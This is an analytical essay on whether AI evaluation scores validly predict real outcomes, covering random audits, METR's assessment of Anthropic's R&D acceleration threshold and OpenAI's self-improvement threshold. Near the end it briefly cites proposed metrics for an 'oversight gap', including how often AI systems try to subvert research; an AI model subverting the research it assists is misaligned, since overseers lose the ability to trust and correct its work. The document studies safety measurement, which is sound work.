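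Schultzberg tried the method on experiments by Upworthy, a media site that showed readers different headlines for the same article and recorded which ones they clicked. After filtering, 183 headline changes remained. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article. The measurements were fairly precise, with κ values of 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. A headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to be released without an experiment, so all 183 changes had to be tested under the rule.

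This is weak evidence about AI evaluations in general, because Schultzberg chose a judge that rated clarity while the outcome was clicks, and a headline that withholds information may well attract more clicks. The example does show that trial-level surrogacy can be missing even when the indicator and the outcome are both measured precisely, and that the rule falls back on experiments when it is missing.

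### Why the rule needs random audits

Under the rule, a company releases changes with large gains on the evaluation without running an experiment, so it observes outcomes only for the changes it still tests. It will not notice if large gains stop leading to better outcomes.

In one of Schultzberg's simulations, changes begin to exploit the evaluation, so that above a true gain of 2 points on it, further gains make the outcome worse. The company considers 150 changes in each period and releases about 19 of them on evaluation results alone. The share of these releases that are harmful rises to 31%, or about six per period, which is three times the promised maximum. Monitoring the changes that still go to A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

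To remedy this, Schultzberg proposes picking some of the releases at random and running an experiment on them anyway. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 periods. The company can audit a release without delaying it by leaving a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

### From product changes to company and national decisions

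A government or AI company that acts on an indicator needs to know whether a change in the indicator predicts a change in the outcome. Errors in both measurements will weaken the observed link. It also has reason to keep collecting outcome data, because the relationship may change. Suppose a regulator lets developers skip a full risk assessment if their model scores low on a test of cyber skills. If developers then find ways to make models better at real attacks without raising the score, the regulator will have no full assessments of those models. Choosing some low-scoring models at random for a full assessment would reveal the problem.

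A decision to block a model's release is harder to audit than a decision to allow it. If a rule blocks the release, nobody sees what harm it would have done, and few regulators would release a random selection of models judged dangerous to find out. They could study a blocked model under controlled conditions, but this wouldn't show how people would have used it.

An A/B test compares two groups of users in the same week, so a holiday or a news event affects both, but a country has no second group to compare with. If losses from cyberattacks rise in the year after a powerful model appears, the causes might include better models, wider use of old models, weaker defences or a war. The worst outcomes may also be so rare that there is no record of them to compare with the indicator.

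The next AI model does not come from the same population as earlier ones, whereas a product team can at least hope that next month's prompt edits will resemble last month's. The most important decisions concern models more capable than any before, and the relationship between scores and outcomes may be different for those models.

The relationship can weaken over time even for a well-studied surrogate. dos Santos and Parast (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers*, consider trials that record both the surrogate and the outcome repeatedly, such as a diabetes trial that followed patients' blood sugar and a sign of kidney damage. At each time, they calculate

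share explained = 1 − (remaining effect / total effect)

The remaining effect is the difference in outcome between treated and untreated patients whose surrogate values have been the same up to that point. Suppose a treatment's total effect is 10 units in each of two years, and the remaining effect is 2 in the first year and 7 in the second. The surrogate explains 80% of the effect in the first year and 30% in the second. Over both years it explains 55%, which is above the 50% that researchers often require of a strong surrogate, even though it was weak by the second year. An AI indicator that agreed well with outcomes from 2023 to 2025 could similarly have become a poor guide to them by 2026.

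### Why two rising series correlate

Without experiments, people often compare an indicator with an outcome over several years. The two will correlate strongly whenever both keep rising, whether or not they are related. Any two straight rising lines have a correlation of exactly 1, so the number of AI models would correlate strongly with the age of any living person.

In this hypothetical example, the indicator and the outcome have a correlation above 0.99.

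| Year | Indicator | Outcome | Change in indicator | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | | |
| 2 | 20 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 31 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 51 | 20 | 11 | 3 |
| 6 | 60 | 25 | 9 | 5 |

The last two columns have a correlation of −1. In years when the indicator rose faster than usual, the outcome rose more slowly than usual. A government that acted only in those years would have missed every year when the outcome rose faster than usual.

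Comparing the yearly changes instead of the levels is called differencing. Analysts can also detrend the data, which means fitting a straight line to each series and comparing how far the values fall above or below their lines. In this example, detrending also gives a correlation of −1. Differencing is safer when shocks to a series last for years, because they can create long rises and falls that a straight line doesn't remove.

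Both methods test whether unusual movements in the indicator are associated with unusual movements in the outcome. A rule about pace depends on the same association, since it uses an unusually fast rise as a warning.

Changes in an indicator and an outcome can be weakly correlated even when the two are linked. In the example, the indicator's yearly gains differ from their average by at most one point, so an error of 2 points in each reading would hide any relationship. The correlation may also be weak because the outcome responds with a delay. Analysts can check for this by comparing this year's change in the indicator with next year's change in the outcome, but if they try many delays and report the best, they will probably find one that fits by chance.

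### How few cases AI history offers

With five yearly changes, the correlation between changes in an indicator and changes in outcomes must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.44 with 20 changes. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, so a yearly comparison that starts there has only three full changes by late 2026. A quarterly comparison has about 14, but one new training method can affect several quarters in a row, so fewer than 14 are independent.

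There are even fewer cases for testing whether a faster rise in an indicator leads to a faster change in outcomes. The measured pace has clearly changed perhaps once, when reasoning models appeared in late 2024, and may have changed again in 2026. Even two cases are too few to show how consistently outcomes follow a change in pace.

Schultzberg's simulations show roughly how much data a dependable rule would need. With 100 past changes and a target of at most 5% harmful releases, the average rate was 3.3%, but 20% of the simulated companies had a rule that exceeded the target. With 400 past changes, 6% did. These companies also had a randomised experiment for every past change, which no government has for a new generation of AI.

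To learn whether larger gains in score bring larger gains in output, researchers need data from many models as well as many companies. If ten companies measure how one new model affects their output, they provide ten estimates of the outcome but only one change in the indicator. Companies could provide some of the data needed by keeping randomly chosen teams on the previous model for a few weeks after each upgrade.

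### Activity and results

AI companies have started to publish evidence on one real outcome, how much AI contributes to their own research. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post from OpenAI, reports that the company's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. A second *Research acceleration* post, from November, reports that this had reached $2,400 by October.

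OpenAI considers such figures easy to collect but hard to interpret. The company's computing power has also grown, which allows more experiments with or without AI agents, and the work that AI cannot do takes up a growing share of researchers' effort. Suppose coding takes 40% of a project's time, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The project then takes 68% of its former time (60% + 8%), so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. An indicator based on coding speed would overstate the project's speedup by a factor of more than three.

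The same could happen in software development generally. If AI tripled the amount of code programmers wrote but raised the number of finished programs by only 50%, someone who used the amount of code as a surrogate for finished programs would overestimate the increase fourfold.

### Success on OpenAI's own research tasks

Agents' success rate on the work researchers give them is closer to the outcome that matters. OpenAI uses an AI system to classify these tasks by how long a human would need and whether the agent succeeded. The November post gives success rates for two groups of tasks.

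| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The results depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to the September post, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months.

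In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that such data contradict the most common forecasts of AI progress. Naam estimates that AI at OpenAI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. The estimate for Google is about 9 minutes. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, using a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon.

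Part of this gap is unsurprising because METR times people who are new to the code. Witkin points out that METR's own engineers did some tasks 5 to 18 times faster than such outsiders. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time a company researcher would need, a task it rates at 16 minutes might rate between 80 minutes and nearly five hours on METR's scale. That would reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

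### A gap in level and a gap in rate

Defenders of time horizons also argue that inflating every horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, a reply Witkin has often heard. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If horizons double every 4.2 months, as AISI found for METR's 80% horizons, performance on real work would trail benchmark performance by about 21 months and rise at the same pace.

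Witkin answers that the factor may depend on the length of the task. For example, specialists might take as long as METR's testers on a 10-minute task but only a tenth as long on a 10-hour one. An increase in the measured horizon from 10 minutes to 10 hours (5.9 doublings) would then be an increase from 10 minutes to one hour (2.6 doublings) in specialists' time. The true doubling time would be more than twice the measured one.

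However, some of Witkin's evidence points to an error that makes growth look slower. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent 25% to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, which makes short tasks look longer than they are. We cannot tell from the argument alone which error is larger.

Naam argues that the real rate is lower. The length of task that agents inside OpenAI can handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied, so the gap was widening.

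OpenAI's November figures allow a rough test. It assumes that success falls with task length along the kind of curve METR uses, and that the typical task is about 2.8 hours long in one group and 5.7 hours in the other. Each month's two success rates then determine a curve, and the curves give these horizons.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
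| 35% | 1 h 34 min | 5 h 39 min | 3.6-fold | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's latest 50% horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, they would have grown nearly fourfold in the same seven months. At the 50% threshold, success on OpenAI's internal tasks therefore rose more slowly than success on METR's tasks, but not dramatically. This supports the reply that a large gap in level can coexist with a much smaller gap in growth rate.

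At 80%, the calculation also shows far slower progress, as Naam found, but this result is fragile. Both groups of tasks are far longer than 16 minutes, so the 80% figures depend on extending the curves well beyond the data. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the doubling time at 80% would have been about 8 months instead of 19, while the doubling time at 50% would still have been about 5 months. Naam's 80% estimate is more trustworthy than this one because it is based on success rates for a wider range of task lengths.

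The slower growth at 80% may also have little to do with task length. If 10% of requests are impossible because they are unclear or the tools are broken, an agent can succeed on at most 90%. To reach 80% overall, it must complete about 89% of the rest. The 80% horizon will then stay short until agents become very reliable, even if their ability to handle long tasks grows quickly. Naam's adjustment for such problems raises the estimated horizon, but its effect on the growth rate depends on whether the share of impossible requests stays the same.

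Changes in what researchers ask agents to do could distort all of these rates. Suppose agents succeed on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else. If monitoring rises from 10% to 30% of requests, overall success will rise from 30% to 41% even though the agents have not improved at anything. The September post reports that use of agents for monitoring rose markedly between January and August. Researchers may also have begun to delegate harder work as they came to trust the agents, which would make progress look slower than it was. OpenAI could largely separate these effects by publishing monthly success rates for each kind of work, or by calculating the average with a fixed mix of tasks.

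### Work that is hard to check

Benchmarks can understate real performance as well as overstate it. By February 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes the results as imperfect but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested. Like METR's tasks, these projects have clear specifications.

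METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) makes a similar distinction. Inside AI companies, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an opponent. In Schultzberg's terms, easily checked work and work that needs judgment are different classes, and a relationship found in one may not hold in the other.

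The way developers train models may explain the gap. They use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Newsroom America explains that this works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to pursue. Like a drug that suppresses arrhythmias, the training may improve the indicator more than the outcome.

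In the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff judged the evaluation designs useless. In another test of judgment, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Meanwhile, according to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but he thought much more work was needed.

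These results show a large gap in level, but they come from one round of testing, so they can't yet show rates of change. The philosophy task is more likely to reveal a rate of change than the design task, because it can register partial improvement. Even a score of zero on the design task does not rule out some ability. If METR's staff had read 30 designs and rejected them all, the models could still be producing useful designs as often as 10% of the time.

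METR could test trial-level surrogacy by giving the same judgment tasks to a series of successive models. If the models that improved most over their predecessors on checkable tasks also improved most on the judgment tasks, time horizons would be a better guide to the automation of research than their critics believe. The test would need many pairs of models, and people would have to score the answers without knowing which model produced them.

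## Anthropic's threshold for a doubled rate of progress

Anthropic has made the pace of AI progress a trigger in its own safety rules. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects its overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they did at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research and development (R&D).
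2. This is plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The worry behind the rule is that AI systems could greatly speed up the building of their successors, causing extreme and risky capabilities to appear suddenly. METR gives this reason in its November report on Anthropic, available in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

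Both conditions leave a lot to judgement. No one can measure "overall capabilities" directly, so an indicator has to stand in for them. The main one in METR's public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose an index rose by 12 points a year on average before AI helped much, but by 15 points a year during its fastest sustained stretch. If it now rises by 27 points a year, the acceleration ratio is 2.25 against the average and 1.8 against the fastest stretch, which is the baseline that matches the policy's wording.

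The words "or expects" mean that a forecast can meet the threshold, even if no one has yet measured a doubling. The word "plausibly" means that the evidence that AI is the cause can fall far short of proof.

### How the estimates developed during 2026

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the automated R&D section of the February report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic based its case partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also criticised the report for not considering that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of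 it.

The next Risk Report came out in August. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates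 the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

"Less than 2" is a poor way to report an estimate with a large error. It could mean 1.2, which would leave Anthropic far from the threshold, or 1.97, which would mean a nearly 50% chance that the company had crossed it.

METR responded to the August report on 5 November with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold by then. The review came out sixteen weeks after that date. An early warning published that late gives outsiders little time to prepare, because a company improving its models at twice the old pace would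 make as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to make in more than seven months.

Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models, also contained estimates of the acceleration. The table includes those that thezvi mentions.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| August Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 |
| August Risk Report, private version | Just under 2 (one indicator implied 1.97) |
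| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |

The acceleration seems to increase across the last three figures, but METR's estimate also covers newer models than the estimate in the Haiku system card does.

The Risk Report's factor of 2 may also differ from the one in the policy. As Benzinga describes it, the report compares research with AI to the same research without AI, whereas the policy compares current progress with earlier progress. Suppose a company used to improve its models by 10 units a year. Now that the easiest improvements are gone, it would manage only 8 units without AI, but it manages 16 with AI. AI has doubled the pace, but progress is only 1.6 times as fast as before. If the company had instead hired enough people to manage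 12 units without AI, and AI raised this to 20, progress would be twice as fast as before even though AI had increased it by only two-thirds.

### What METR examined

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, data on code and headcount, internal surveys, and figures on its spending on running AI agents. METR's staff also conducted about 15 interviews. According to thezvi, two of the researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration met with METR frequently. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

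METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company could redact anything not public. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on something it had to leave out.

Its central conclusion is that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true ratio was closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of the METR staff who worked on the project shared this judgement, but some disagreed. The judgement draws on the redacted evidence as well as AECI.

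The ratio of 1.9 comes from AECI alone. METR's summary of the result, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, is that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR had reasons to expect a smaller effect. Each improvement in AI tends to take more work than the last, and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a large acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi. Many informed people were surprised, which is a reason to want strong evidence for a doubling but also suggests that METR did not simply find what it was looking for.

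### A ratio that depends on the scale

AECI combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, as Epoch's index does, so the estimated acceleration depends on how the method converts scores into units of capability. METR tested this by changing its assumption about how difficulty is distributed among tasks. Brinsa reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

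The ambiguity that Lewis described also affects this index, which a company may use to apply its own safety policy. The ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.1 if a point gained after October 2025 represented 58% as much improvement as a point gained earlier, and would rise to 2.9 if it represented about 1.5 times as much. If most of these scales fit the scores equally well, the scores can't show which is right. AECI alone is therefore compatible both with almost no acceleration and with nearly a tripling of the rate of progress.

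The published confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 does not account for this problem, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of scale or the choice of models. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 better represents the uncertainty in the ratio, though it is a judgement rather than a calculation.

### The newest models and the conditions of testing

Three unreleased models provide much of the evidence that the faster pace has lasted. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Without them, a single jump at Claude Mythos would remain a plausible explanation for the faster pace.

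But these models come at the end of the record, where scores have the most influence on the slope, and they probably share many training methods. Suppose AECI had risen by 15 points a year before October 2025 and by 28.5 in the following year, a ratio of 1.9. If the latest models all scored 3 points too high because their training happened to suit the benchmarks, the true ratio would be 1.7, and testing more models from the same family would not reveal the error.

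METR's access solved one problem with public data. According to Brinsa, the assessment records when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so released and unreleased models can appear on the same timeline. If the older models are dated the same way, differences in the delay before public release can't distort the trend.

METR worked from scores that Anthropic had produced, and neither requested nor received permission to run the unreleased models. It saw sample tasks, graded answers and how much agents had spent on the tasks, so it could look for signs that test conditions had changed. But it could not rerun an old model and a new one with the same tools and budget, which is the most direct way to separate better models from better elicitation. A few such runs would have strengthened the estimate considerably.

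METR's baseline could also be too low or too high. It may have been unusually slow, as METR cautioned, and the policy calls for the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If that rate was 20% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But AI already helped with some research in 2025. If this raised the pace, METR's baseline includes part of the effect that the threshold is meant to detect, and the true ratio would be higher. The two errors may not cancel out, and there is not enough public evidence to estimate either.

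### How close 1.9 is to 2

Even on METR's chosen scale, the data do not show whether the ratio has reached 2, because the interval extends from well below 2 to well above it. If one loosely treats the interval as a probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40% to 56%, depending on the distribution's assumed shape.

A rule about a ratio of 2 therefore needs to specify how certain the company must be. METR's interval runs from 0.79 to 1.47 times its estimate. If future intervals had the same proportions, a cautious rule that took effect when the upper end passed 2 would do so at an estimate of about 1.4. A rule that waited for the lower end to pass 2 would take effect at about 2.5. The estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 in the system cards would already be high enough for the cautious rule, but METR's estimate would still be too low for the second rule.

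The policy's phrase "observe or expect" fits neither rule exactly, but it does suggest that Anthropic shouldn't wait for statistical proof.

### What AECI leaves out

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where success can be clearly defined, and is less certain how far the acceleration extends to broader, vaguer work. The threshold refers to overall capabilities, which are broader than what the index measures.

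The ratio may be too high because the index focuses on easily checked tasks. It may also be too low. METR's reasons for this include evidence that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, and signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months. These two possibilities suggest that the link between the index and real outcomes has varied. If so, the index could understate progress in one period and overstate it in the next, and a ratio between the two periods would contain both errors.

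One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that with AI's help they now test many more. But as Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes only an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. The number of ideas researchers try measures activity, as does the amount of code reported in OpenAI's posts on its own research.

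### How much of the acceleration AI caused

Anthropic's second condition is about the cause of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration. According to Brinsa, METR subjectively estimates AI's share at about 80%.

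A ratio of 1.9 means that progress has sped up by 0.9 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of this increase, it added 0.72 and everything else added 0.18. Progress would then be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, and about 1.7 times with only AI's contribution. If the policy required AI alone to double the rate, the overall ratio would have to reach 2.25, assuming AI still caused 80% of the increase. Cotra's summary can also be read as a weaker requirement, that progress double for any reason and that AI be a plausible main cause.

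Training compute is only one of the inputs that could explain the rise. Companies also use computing power for experiments, buy data and hire researchers, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. But Cotra argues that the old rate of progress already depended on steady growth in staff and computing power to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, hiring at the earlier rate of growth would have kept Anthropic's progress roughly constant, and only faster growth in hiring could explain an acceleration. Anthropic's headcount over time would help to settle this. METR saw that data, but the public did not see METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

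The redactions therefore affect the two conditions differently. Outsiders can examine the AECI result in some detail, including how sensitive it is to different assumptions. But they must largely trust METR on the cause of the acceleration, and METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

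### Working back from a doubling to researchers' productivity

To check whether AI could have caused the acceleration, Cotra calculates in three steps how much more productive AI would have to make researchers.

A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, and compute still adds one, algorithms must add three for total progress to double from two units to four. That is three times as much as before. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives the same range, 2.5 to 3, but lowers the bottom to 2 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

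Second, finding better algorithms requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, and computing power stays on its old path, the pace of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour:

required increase in labour = (increase in algorithmic pace)²

An increase of 2 to 3 in the pace of algorithmic progress then requires an increase of 4 to 9 in labour.

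Third, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to about tenfold, but is very uncertain about it.

This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that figure with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express.

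The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The square in the formula comes from assuming that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, making algorithms improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast would take about 4 to 5 times as much labour. If it had a weight of 0.3, it would take about 20 to 40 times as much. So a poll result of 4 or 40 could also have seemed to confirm the model.

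Self-reports are also unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, participants thought AI had made their work 3 times as fast at the median, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR expects gains in speed to overstate gains in value in general. If the same ratio held at Anthropic, a 12-fold gain in speed would mean about a 6- to 8-fold gain in value. METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

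The amount of code produced is a more objective starting point. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, finds that under several standard economic models, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

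In a simple model, research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power 0.4, if everything else stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 2.3. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as it was before 2025. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output is multiplied by 4<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 1.7.

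Doubling researchers' output would also fall far short of doubling AI progress. In Cotra's model, it would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast. If algorithms and training compute had contributed equally before, overall progress would then be about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's result is a lower bound for the spring of 2026, so it doesn't contradict METR's estimate for October, but it provides little evidence that Anthropic had reached the threshold. People could easily mistake a doubling of researchers' output for the policy's threshold, which is a doubling of the rate of progress.

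### Whether Anthropic crossed the threshold

A few days before METR's report, Anthropic said in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. After METR published its results, Cotra judged that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted report.

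The policy's wording gives Cotra's reading some support, because the first condition is met without further measurement if Anthropic expects its progress to reach twice the old rate. A company that says it may imminently meet the threshold seems close to expecting this. But "may" is weaker than "expects", and companies use these filings to warn investors even about events they think unlikely. The estimate of 1.9 is also nearly 2, and METR saw no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

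The best objection to Cotra's reading is that it may use the wrong baseline. She compares progress in the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it, while METR's main comparison begins in March 2024. Neither Cotra nor METR chose a period for having the fastest sustained progress before AI helped. If Anthropic progressed faster in an earlier period, it could accept all of METR's figures and still conclude that it had not reached the threshold. It would then have to say which period it had used and explain why AI contributed little at the time.

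On the public evidence, Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but it is uncertain whether it has doubled by the policy's definition. The second condition is easier to meet, because the policy requires only that AI is plausibly the main cause, and METR found that it is.

Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying the policy at Anthropic, replied to METR on the day of publication. He wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In his full statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he also defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR.

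This argument applies most clearly to technical details, such as which research tasks AI does best. It applies less well to the baseline period and the level of certainty Anthropic requires before it considers the threshold crossed, because the company could publish both without helping its competitors. McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. If Anthropic first names the baseline and the required certainty in that analysis, when it already knows the result, outsiders will have reason to wonder whether the result influenced the choice.

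### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's safety rules also include a threshold for the pace of progress, but a much higher one. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist. It also reaches that level if it brings about a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and the faster pace lasts for several months.

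Measurement errors matter much less at a ratio of 5 than at a ratio of 2. If the choice of scale distorted OpenAI's estimate as much as METR's, a measured ratio of 5 could mean anything from about 2.9 to 7.6, and even 2.9 would be a dramatic acceleration. The same distortion at a measured ratio of 2 gives a range of about 1.2 to 3.1.

OpenAI's threshold is clearer but would take effect later. After three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would have made 15 months of progress at the old rate. Anthropic's threshold should take effect much sooner, when the acceleration is smaller and harder to measure. OpenAI's other criterion, a superhuman research scientist, does not depend on pace and could provide an earlier warning.

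A "generation" is also not a fixed amount of progress. To apply the rule, OpenAI would have to judge whether the step between two new models equals the step from o1 to o3. That requires an interval scale, or at least a consistent way to judge the size of a step, because the new models are in a range of capability that no model had reached in 2024.

### Measures that could supplement the index

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and the consequences of that automation. They consider benchmarks insufficient because benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and may not reflect how much faster people work in practice. They recommend using several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly.

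Some of the metrics could help with the questions that METR's public evidence leaves open.

| Proposed metric | What it could show at Anthropic | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials that compare humans and AI | How much AI helps, without relying on staff's impressions | Trials of short tasks may not represent months of research |
| How researchers spend their time | Which parts of the work still depend on people | The work itself changes as AI takes over some of it |
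| Number of researchers | Whether hiring sped up along with progress | New staff may be more or less skilled than earlier ones |
| How the company divides its computing power | Whether experiments received a larger share | More efficient software can increase output without extra computing power |
| Share of R&D spending on capital | Whether AI and computing power are replacing labour | The share also changes with salaries and chip prices |

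METR had access to several kinds of data on this list, including headcount, computing power and staff surveys. So for at least one company, the main obstacle is disclosing the data rather than collecting it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals or averages for the whole industry. This would answer McCandlish's concern about giving competitors a guide, but an average can hide a doubling at one company. If one of four developers doubles its rate of progress and the other three don't speed up, the average ratio of new rate to old is 1.25.

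Besides pace, Chan and colleagues propose metrics for the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They would track how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions, how many errors in AI's work people catch, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. A company might become more worried if it used AI for more high-stakes decisions while also finding more errors in AI's research. They also recommend tracking safety research and capabilities research separately, since AI may speed up one more than the other.

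The pace of research doesn't determine whether oversight keeps up. If AI doubles the amount of research a company needs to review, and the company also doubles its capacity for review, it has crossed the threshold without letting oversight fall behind. Another company's research output might grow by only 40% while it cuts its review capacity by half. Each reviewer then has nearly three times as much work, though the company may still be below the threshold. An acceleration ratio can't show which company's oversight has fallen behind, however precisely it is measured.

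## Whether validation must come before use in decisions

Anthropic adopted its threshold for a doubled rate of progress before anyone had shown that an index can measure such a doubling. A drug company, however, would have to show that a questionnaire detects change before putting the results on a label. But AI could become dangerous before anyone finishes checking the indicators that are supposed to give warning. A third option is to use an indicator provisionally while collecting evidence about it.

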